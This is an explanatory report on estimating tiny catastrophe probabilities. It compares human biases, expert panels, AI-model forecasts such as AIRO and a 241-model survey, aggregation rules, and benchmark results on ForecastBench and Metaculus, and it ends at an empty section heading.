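The classic evidence that people inflate small probabilities comes from a 1979 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their study, 72% of participants preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to a certain gain of 5 pounds, and 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The two options in each choice had the same expected value, so most participants acted as if 0.1% were a larger chance than it is.

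People tend to make the opposite error when they learn about a risk from experience. In a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, participants learned about gambles by sampling their outcomes instead of reading the probabilities. They chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because many had drawn too few samples to see one. Everyday experience is a similarly limited sample for judging the risk of a global catastrophe, whereas a survey question describes the event and draws attention to it.

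Even skilled forecasters sometimes round a small chance down to zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counted the exact zeros in the tournament's answers to four extinction questions. On each question, between 5 and 10 of roughly 160 forecasters answered zero, and at least two-thirds of those who did were superforecasters.

People may seem to inflate small probabilities partly because of how researchers measure their judgments. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) presents a model in which people who find a comparison difficult give answers closer to the middle of the scale. Suppose a lottery offers a 1% chance of $100. Someone asked for an equally good sure payment might say $5, as if the chance were 5%. If she is instead asked what chance of $100 is as good as a sure $1, she might also move toward the middle and say 5%, as if a 5% chance were only 1%. She seems to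 overweight small probabilities when she answers the first question and to underweight them when she answers the second. These experiments also measure choices about money rather than beliefs, and a person can believe that a chance is 0.1% and still choose to worry about it.

### Remedies and their tests

Morris proposes giving forecasters a known risk, such as death by lightning, and asking whether the risk being estimated is higher or lower. Karger tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, using deaths from bee and wasp stings in the United States. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the risk for lightning was 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual risk of around 1 in 50,000. But lightning and bee stings are similar risks with good statistics, and Karger did not know whether reference risks help on average. Early results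 from a few hundred people in a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov suggested that some formats produce more accurate estimates of small probabilities than others.

Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, suggested asking for the order of magnitude first, for example whether the chance lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it down. He also suggested showing forecasters what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% for all biological extinction risks and 0.8% for natural pandemics would learn that she attributes 80% of the total to natural pandemics, and could then revise either number. Forecasters can use the stepwise method without knowing anything about lightning deaths, but the first set of ranges may anchor their answers.

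Comparing events in pairs did not improve language models' probability estimates in *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025), although it seems easier than giving each event a number. The paper used GPT-4o to judge which of two statements was more likely, given a short passage for each. Estimates built from these comparisons matched the reference probabilities no better than estimates from asking directly. The comparisons were most reliable when the two probabilities were far apart. The passages were unrelated, as a pandemic and an AI catastrophe largely are, but the experiment did not test people or focus on very small probabilities.

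The evidence on training is mixed. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes an experiment in which some participants received about 30 minutes of training while others read popular articles about forecasting. The trained group was then more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 new forecasters who had received probability training with 199 who had not, and found no statistically significant gain in accuracy, although the trained forecasters used more of the taught strategies in their reasoning. Both studies used ordinary geopolitical questions, so neither shows whether training helps people distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk.

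Researchers could also screen forecasters for skill and give more weight to the best. Ma (2024) compared tests in which people stated the probability of an event with tests in which they stated quantiles, such as the value that a quantity has a 25% chance of falling below. Ma measured whether people who did well on some questions also did well on the rest, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. In the first survey, the five versions of the probability test scored between 0.06 and 0.50, and the versions of the quantile test scored between 0.54 and 0.71. A test for skill with catastrophic risks might therefore work better if people estimated numbers of deaths rather than the probability of a disaster.

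There is good evidence that forecasters can make fine distinctions at ordinary probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) found that 888,328 geopolitical forecasts became significantly less accurate when rounded into broad categories like those American intelligence analysts use. According to a summary by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the benefit of precision did not depend on a forecaster's training or skill with numbers. One of the official categories, "very unlikely", covers 5% to 20%, so the finding supports distinctions much coarser than those between tiny probabilities.

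### The accuracy check of 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and that both groups were far more accurate than the educated public. But the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's.

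Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. The other three AI outcomes in the table are scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY).

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
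|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

The Olympiad result alone is weak evidence against the superforecasters. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% happen about once in 43 cases. If each of 38 independent questions had one outcome that deserved a 2.3% chance, at least one of those outcomes would occur 59% of the time. Picking out the worst miss after the results are known therefore makes any group look worse than it is. The result does favor the experts over the superforecasters, by 3.7 to 1.

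Together, the four AI results are stronger evidence than any one alone, because they all favor the experts. If they were independent, the ratios in the table would multiply to about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models drove all four results. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to that for one question, 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. The results support the view that superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less.

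The superforecasters and experts disagree about what powerful AI would do, as well as how fast it will develop. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or to transform the economy as much, would arrive by 2070. On this assumption, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A reader who thinks the superforecasters were wrong about the speed could therefore multiply their estimate by about four, but the experts' estimate on the same assumption would still be six times higher.

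The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so weighting people by their short-run scores would do little to settle the dispute. Longer records exist for a few other subjects. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, which is rare, but they did not have the same advantage on every subject.

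### Why two expert panels disagree about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

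MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* seems far more alarming. It is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Its 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to loss of privacy. For 18 of these risks, their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10%.

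| Panel | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal panel, experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.08% (slow) to 1% (rapid) |
| Longitudinal panel, experts | The same | By 2050 | 1% to 5% |
| Longitudinal panel, experts | The same | By 2100 | 2% to 10% |
| Longitudinal panel, experts | AI event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion | By 2050 | 62% |
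| MIT, experts | Catastrophic harm from one kind of risk | 2025–2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

MIT's 10% estimate for the period to 2030 is 10 to 125 times the longitudinal panel's figures. Different definitions of "catastrophic" could account for most of that difference. The MIT study counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The longitudinal panel required about 800 million deaths.

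The longitudinal panel's answers show how much the definition of an event can matter even when the experts stay the same. The experts considered the smaller event, with a threshold of 50 deaths, 12 to 62 times as likely as a global catastrophe by 2050. Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance by then, which was higher than the experts' estimate, and the public gave it 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. The wording suggests that this answer assumed the event would happen by 2050. If so, the experts' overall chance by 2031 was about 16%, which is close to MIT's range, although 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million.

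The MIT results are harder to compare with a single probability because they cover 24 separate risks. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the categories overlap, since one AI-assisted cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and security failures. If the overlap were complete, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 10%.

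The scenarios differ too. For MIT's headline figures, the experts assumed that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks. When they assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards instead, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The longitudinal panel's scenarios specify how fast AI improves, and forecasters judge for themselves how society would respond.

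Part of the remaining gap may come from how the answers were summarized and what format they were given in. MIT published averages, while the longitudinal panel published medians. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 50%, the median is 1% and the average is 5.9%. MIT's experts also divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed categories lean toward equal shares, which would be 20% each here. That tendency could raise estimates for the catastrophic level even among experts who think a catastrophe very unlikely. A researcher could measure the effect by giving half of one panel the five levels and asking the other half directly for the probability of a catastrophe, with the same definition and deadline.

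## What AI models say when asked about catastrophic risk

Researchers can put a survey question to hundreds of language models in a day, for about a cent per answer. As with human panels, the results depend on the definition of the event, the response format and the averaging method. A model may also give a different number each time someone asks, and most models have learned from much of the same text.

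### How AIRO gets its numbers

AIRO's forecasts come from four models. The Forecasting Research Institute chooses the eligible models that score highest on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and takes no more than one from each model family. At the launch on 11 September 2026, the models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic.

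Each week the models search the web separately and submit probabilities for periods ranging from six months to the rest of the century. AIRO publishes every model's forecast and the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two forecasts. The table gives the medians from 10 September 2026.

| Event | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
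| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

Only the twelve-month figures and the 2030 figure for AI are estimates of low probabilities. The 6% estimate for 2050 is three times the 2% that the institute's expert panel gave a few months earlier.

For 2050, the four models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median is the average of the middle two forecasts, and neither exceeds 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the forecasts were therefore similar, and Opus 5's was at most a third of any of them. The median would still have been 6% if Opus 5's forecast had been 0.001%.

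AIRO also covers the risk that AI will disempower humanity, and the total harm from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI systems. For these harms, deaths, illness or economic damage can each reach the threshold. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so a forecast for it covers economic damage as well as deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute trusts the forecasts mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026. However, ForecastBench scores only questions that resolve. The institute adds that models can answer many more questions than people without tiring, and can update their answers as events unfold. It is cautious in its claims, saying that the ForecastBench result gives "some basis" for believing that AI forecasting may now be the best available, and describing automated forecasting as a promising supplement to asking people.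 It also calls its forecasts for different policy scenarios preliminary.

### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

AIRO also asks how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Each model first forecasts the highest score on the Epoch index six months ahead. It then estimates the risk again, assuming the score turns out above or below its median forecast.

In September 2026, the median forecast of the score for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded, the estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That increase would raise the published median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had already scored 174 by November.

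There are two reasons for caution about the factor of 1.42. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind the top superforecasters. He also distinguishes conditional from causal questions. A high score in March might be a sign of a race between companies that would be dangerous in other ways, so the factor does not measure how much risk the extra capability itself would add.

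### One question for 241 models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked far more models a single, broader question, taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk asked for the probability, with no deadline, that future advances in AI would drive humanity extinct or permanently and severely disempower it.

Kauk started with the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. He removed duplicates, specialized products, and models without usable answers or complete data, which left 241 models from 33 developers. He queried each one five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from no reasoning to maximum effort, without web access. Each answer contained a probability, the model's 90% confidence range for that probability, the most likely cause and a short explanation.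 The experiment took 3,330 queries and cost about $35.

| Group | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% | 23.0 points |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. Part of this difference comes from averaging, because each model's figure is the mean of five runs and each researcher answered once. Kauk reports a reliability of 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the mean of five, where 1 means that differences between answers come entirely from differences between models and their settings. Single answers from the models would therefore have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

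A reliability of 0.54 means that nearly half of the variation between single answers was random, which makes one answer from a chatbot a noisy measure of that model's estimate. A typical model's answers would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points between runs, so a model that averages 10% could easily answer 6% one time and 14% the next.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. Kauk used price as a rough proxy for capability and adjusted for release date, developer region and other differences. A tenfold higher price went with 29% higher estimated odds of catastrophe, so the estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later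 ones.

More reasoning effort barely changed the estimates but widened the ranges around them. Maximum effort raised the upper end of the range by 2.7 points compared with medium effort, and turning reasoning off lowered it by 1.5. Models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers at default settings.

The association with price matters for AIRO because it replaces its models as more capable ones appear. If more capable models also give higher answers to AIRO's questions, its estimates could rise without any change in the world. AIRO could separate the effect of a new model from the effect of real events by running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks after each replacement.

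Kauk's 10% does not contradict AIRO's 0.01%. His question covers all future time and includes disempowerment without mass death, while AIRO's figure covers one year and requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity. His results also don't show how reliably models estimate tiny probabilities. A random error of 4 percentage points is modest relative to 10% but would be 400 times AIRO's estimate. Errors presumably shrink as estimates do, but Kauk did not ask a question that would show by how much.

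### Why agreement is weak evidence

Nearly all the models' estimates fall between 3.5% and 15.8%, but Kauk does not think they are independent. If they are not, their agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had each studied the risk independently. The survey question and its published results may have been in the models' training data, and 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Developers also train models in how to answer sensitive questions, and similar training methods could produce similar answers. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus about AI risk that does not exist among people.

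The models' median estimate lies between the surveyed researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, so the models did not simply repeat the survey's headline result. Kauk also considers a more favorable explanation, that capable models have begun to understand what AI systems can do and base their estimates partly on that. The closer agreement and wider ranges of newer models would fit either this explanation or shared training text. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

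The formula for the effective sample size, used earlier for questions with shared causes, also applies to forecasters with shared errors. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, then 241 models provide about as much information as two independent ones, and thousands more would add almost no information. AIRO's four models would provide as much as 1.6 independent models. The true correlation for catastrophe estimates is unknown, but these four come from only two companies, which makes shared errors more likely.

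Evidence from other subjects suggests that the correlation is high. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Aitchison and colleagues in which forecasts from leading models were often highly correlated, while weaker but more varied models added useful information. It also cites a finding by Jeddi and colleagues that more accurate models tend to agree more closely with human crowds. AIRO chose the four most capable models, so its forecasts may be individually more skilled but less independent.

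### Wording and response format

Researchers have tested many ways of asking models for forecasts, but the experiments described here used ordinary questions and did not score answers below 1% separately.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 38 prompts on 100 questions from ForecastBench. They used four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. Each of the others added one instruction, such as to start from a base rate, to imagine a failure or to consider a promised tip.

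Most instructions made little difference. In the main analysis, only two had a statistically significant effect, and both made the forecasts worse. One told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from an initial probability and revising it for each piece of evidence. It worsened the average Brier score by 0.030, a large change when the models scored around 0.21 and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Asking how often similar events had happened improved the score by 0.011, and asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur improved it by 0.014, but these two gains were significant only in a simpler analysis.

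The prompt about 100 cases would be a poor choice for rare events because the smallest whole-number answer above zero is one, or 1%. Expressing AIRO's 0.01% as a whole number would require at least 10,000 imaginary cases.

People gave far lower estimates when a survey switched from percentages to odds and added a list of examples of rare events. The closest experiment with models is weak evidence on whether they would react the same way. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt written by superforecasters that asked for odds. It worsened the average Brier score by 0.023, the only significant effect among 18 longer prompts. But the prompt also made the models restate the question, invent related events and estimate the odds again for each one before giving a final answer as a percentage, and any of these steps could have worsened the score.

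A researcher can ask for quantiles of a quantity instead of the probability of an event. AIRO asks for both. It asks for the median and 75th percentile of a future index score, and for the probability that harm will pass each of several thresholds. Answers for several thresholds describe part of a distribution and show how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows.

Kauk's 90% ranges are different because they describe a model's uncertainty about its own probability. For a yes-or-no event, such a range cannot replace the single number. If a model's range is 0.001% to 1%, a government comparing the cost of a safeguard with the expected deaths still needs the average probability. That average depends mostly on how much weight the model gives to the top of the range, which cannot be worked out from the two endpoints.

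Some users ask for a verbal estimate instead of a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests whether models can turn a probability from 0 to 100 into a short phrase and then turn the phrase back into a similar number. Even a model that did this well would lose the difference between 0.01% and 0.1%, since "almost impossible" could describe both.

### Rounding, floors and corrections

Instructions about precision usually target the middle of the scale. Ye and colleagues asked some of their models to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7 and showed them a sample answer with two decimal places. In the same prompt, they told the models never to answer 0 or 1 unless the outcome was truly impossible or certain. A model that obeyed and copied the two decimal places would have to give 1%, the smallest probability above zero in that format, for every rare event. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) used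 a prompt requesting a single decimal number between 0 and 1. Kauk told models to use as many decimal places as they needed, which is a better instruction for small risks. Schoenegger and colleagues warned models against round numbers and found no gain in accuracy.

Many forecasting systems also adjust a model's answer afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, recommends capping, which means moving extreme answers back to a fixed limit. On ordinary questions, this limits the harm from a confident mistake and loses little accuracy. For a rare catastrophe, however, a lower limit of 1% would turn an estimate of 0.01% into 1%.

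The review also recommends recalibration, which corrects a model's answers using its past errors. A common version changes the odds according to

new odds = *e*^*a* × (old odds)^*b*,

where a program chooses *a* and *b* to fit resolved questions. Suppose a model has been too timid, and the best fit is *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5. A forecast of 10% then becomes 3.6%, a reasonable correction. A forecast of 0.01% becomes 0.0001%, a hundred times lower, even though the fit may have included no events that rare.

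The usual measure of calibration would probably not reveal the problem. Peng and colleagues, like many others, sort forecasts into ten equal-width bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the events happened. Every forecast below 10% falls into the same bin. If a model gave 0.01% to events whose true probability was 1%, the average gap would be at most about one percentage point, and larger errors elsewhere in the bin could hide it.

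### Search access

A model with search can learn about events after its training ended. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, systems that search repeatedly and adjust their queries do better than systems that retrieve documents once. In a survey of bot builders from a fall 2025 forecasting tournament, bots with more research providers tended to score higher (correlation 0.42), though this may be partly because better builders used more providers. No single provider gave a significant advantage.

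When models search for information about catastrophic risk, the most relevant pages often contain other people's estimates, including expert surveys, market prices and AIRO's own dashboard. A model that reads last week's AIRO figure may stay close to it, and if two models find the same survey, their estimates become less independent. Kauk's models could not search, so any published estimates they had seen came from their training data. An experimenter could measure the effect of search by comparing runs that have full access with runs in which every page that states a probability is hidden.

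### Repeated runs

A model's answers vary from run to run, so developers often run it several times and combine the results. Turtel and colleagues found that the median of five answers was generally better than a single answer. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that also takes the median of five answers, in this case to forecast whether company takeovers will go through. The paper cites earlier research showing that five runs give most of the benefit of a larger number.

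The variation between runs depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The takeover system used a low temperature of 0.2, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* used 0.7. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Close agreement between runs may therefore result from a low temperature rather than good evidence, and extra runs cannot remove an error the model makes every time.

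A failed run can badly distort the average when the estimate is small. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that makes five runs and counts a failed run as 50%. If the other four runs give 95%, the failure lowers the arithmetic mean to 86%. If they give 0.01%, it raises the mean to 10%, which is a thousand times too high. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives 0.06%, and the median stays at 0.01%. For rare events, a developer should discard or repeat a failed run.

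### Combining very unequal estimates

Different models can disagree by orders of magnitude, and the estimate then depends heavily on how the organizer combines their answers. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by their number. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds of *k* forecasts and takes the *k*th root:

combined odds = ( *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) × … × *p*ₖ/(1 − *p*ₖ) )^(1/*k*).

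This gives the same result as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The harmonic mean averages the values 1/*p* and inverts the result, so the lowest estimates dominate it.

Suppose four models give an AI-caused catastrophe probabilities of 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. As odds, these are 1 to 9,999 for the first two models, 1 to 999 for the third and 1 to 9 for the fourth. Multiplying the four odds and taking the fourth root gives about 1 to 974, or 0.10%. The table compares this result with those of the other rules and shows what happens when one model changes its answer.

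| Rule | Original estimates | Highest estimate is 1% instead of 10% | One estimate is 0% instead of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.53% | 0.28% | 2.53% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.10% | 0.056% | 0% |
| Median | 0.055% | 0.055% | 0.055% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.019% | 0.019% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean of the four answers is 46 times their median. The 10% answer accounts for almost all of the arithmetic mean but affects the median only by being in the upper half. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, regardless of the other answers. Peng and colleagues use that convention in their comparison, except when another forecast is 100%.

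That comparison combined forecasts from pairs of models on ForecastBench questions and measured how often a pair matched or beat a stronger third model. With the arithmetic mean, 6.2% of 1,121 pairs did so, compared with 4.6% for the geometric mean of odds and 4.1% for the harmonic mean. With a weighted sum, using weights fitted to earlier results, 28.1% did. Combining five models instead of two helped little.

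These results cannot show which rule suits catastrophes, because the researchers fitted the weights and compared the rules using the Brier score, which barely distinguishes between tiny probabilities.

The best way to combine the four forecasts depends on why the models disagree. If a reader thinks one model has the right analysis but has no idea which, the laws of probability give the arithmetic mean, 2.53%. If all four had the same evidence and made random errors in the order of magnitude, the median or the geometric mean of odds is a better guide. Disagreements about AI risk are often about which argument is correct, and in such cases AIRO's median can leave out a minority view that would dominate the expected loss. However, one careless answer of 10% can largely determine the arithmetic mean. AIRO publishes the separate forecasts, so readers can calculate both the median and the mean.

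## The record of AI forecasters on ordinary questions

The Forecasting Research Institute trusts AIRO mainly because AI systems now forecast ordinary events, such as elections and price changes, about as well as superforecasters do. The evidence for this is good for events with a chance of 10% or 50%, but very little of it concerns events with a chance of 0.1%.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench tests AI systems on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, because models may already have seen the answers to older questions during training (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). A new set of questions comes out every two weeks, and developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts.

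Half of the questions, called "market questions", come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. A program writes the other half, called "dataset questions", from templates and public statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Systems give up to eight forecasts for each dataset question, for dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead. The first round was in July 2024, so the target dates for forecasts three or more years ahead have not yet arrived.

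The leaderboard converts Brier scores into a "Brier Index",

index = 100 × (1 − √*B*),

where *B* is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. A forecaster who always says 50% gets about 50. For market questions, *B* is the average of

(*p* − *y*)² − (*m* − *y*)² + *C*,

where *p* is the forecast, *y* is the outcome, *m* is the market price on the day forecasts were due, and *C* is the average squared error of market prices across all the questions. A forecaster therefore gains only by being more accurate than the market. The overall score is the average of the market score and the dataset score.

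### The parity finding

Superforecasters were clearly ahead of the AI models when the benchmark began. In the 2024 comparison, the best models only roughly matched the public's median forecast. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) still found a modest lead for superforecasters over GPT-4.5, the best model at the time.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the submissions from xAI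 and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions only, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

Finding no difference does not prove that none exists, and the institute says the results fit parity better than a win for AI. By October the best systems scored 68.9 overall and the superforecasters 68.5, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent on a Russian-language technology site.

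Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. AI systems have improved since then and have answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

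A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had also observed earlier in the year that if enough AI systems take the test every two weeks, one of them will eventually pass the human score by chance.

AIRO may also fall short of the parity reached on ForecastBench, because its forecasts come from general models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, while the system at the top of the leaderboard was built for forecasting. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models were about six months behind specialized ones.

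### Contests on Metaculus

Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time, so the human baseline is current. Its Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, de Neufville found AI systems in five of the top ten places of the summer Cup, including first. Eclibra reports that Mantic, a London company, won that Cup with a system that finished ahead of all 676 human entrants. Anyone can enter the Cup, although Eclibra calls these entrants superforecasters. The fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

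Luck has a large effect on a ranking based on fifty questions. Mantic's system was only fifth on 20 August, 128 points behind the leader. Alexander noted that only two of the top ten people from the spring Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer Cup, and that one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th.

A second Metaculus contest, FutureEval, is a more careful test. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on one set of questions and compares their combined forecasts with those of ten professional forecasters, or "Pros", on a different set. The Pros have three days per question and can discuss it with each other, but the bots cannot see their forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

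100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened).

A score of −1.25 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 49.4% when the Pros gave it 50%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
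| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the summer result. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. Selecting the bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

These results weaken Good Judgment's objection. In July it cited Metaculus' reports that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin", but the next two seasons reported were close to a tie. The Pros also worked as a live team, which is how Good Judgment says superforecasters should work. But the samples are small. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

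### Starting from the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system can therefore get a respectable score by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much seeing the market price improves AI forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the price. On market questions, they scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse on average.

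Dominus then tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to being significantly more accurate, with Brier scores better than the market's by an average of 0.0220 and 0.0173. Each result would be significant if it were the only test, and Dominus argues that they can be read that way because other people had singled out these two entries before the analysis.

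The calculation compares the 442 entries with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the price they were shown. The test is therefore harder than Dominus suggests by writing that the entries lost to the price they were shown. On the published index, 69 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored higher than someone who copied the price shown. Some may have done so by luck, and others by looking up a newer price.

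The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. Starting from a good price is sensible, but it limits what the score can show about forecasting catastrophes, which have no reliable price to start from. It can also carry the favorite-longshot bias into forecasts of unlikely events, and ForecastBench hardly penalizes this. If a contract trades at 2 cents and the event has a 0.1% chance, a forecaster who corrects the price to 0.1% gains only 0.0004 if the event doesn't happen, about one fifty-fifth of Cassi's average margin over the market.

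The *Financial Times* compared an AI system's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions with the market's. Good Judgment reports that the AI only matched the market and wrote in its explanations that it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

### Leaked answers and lucky bets

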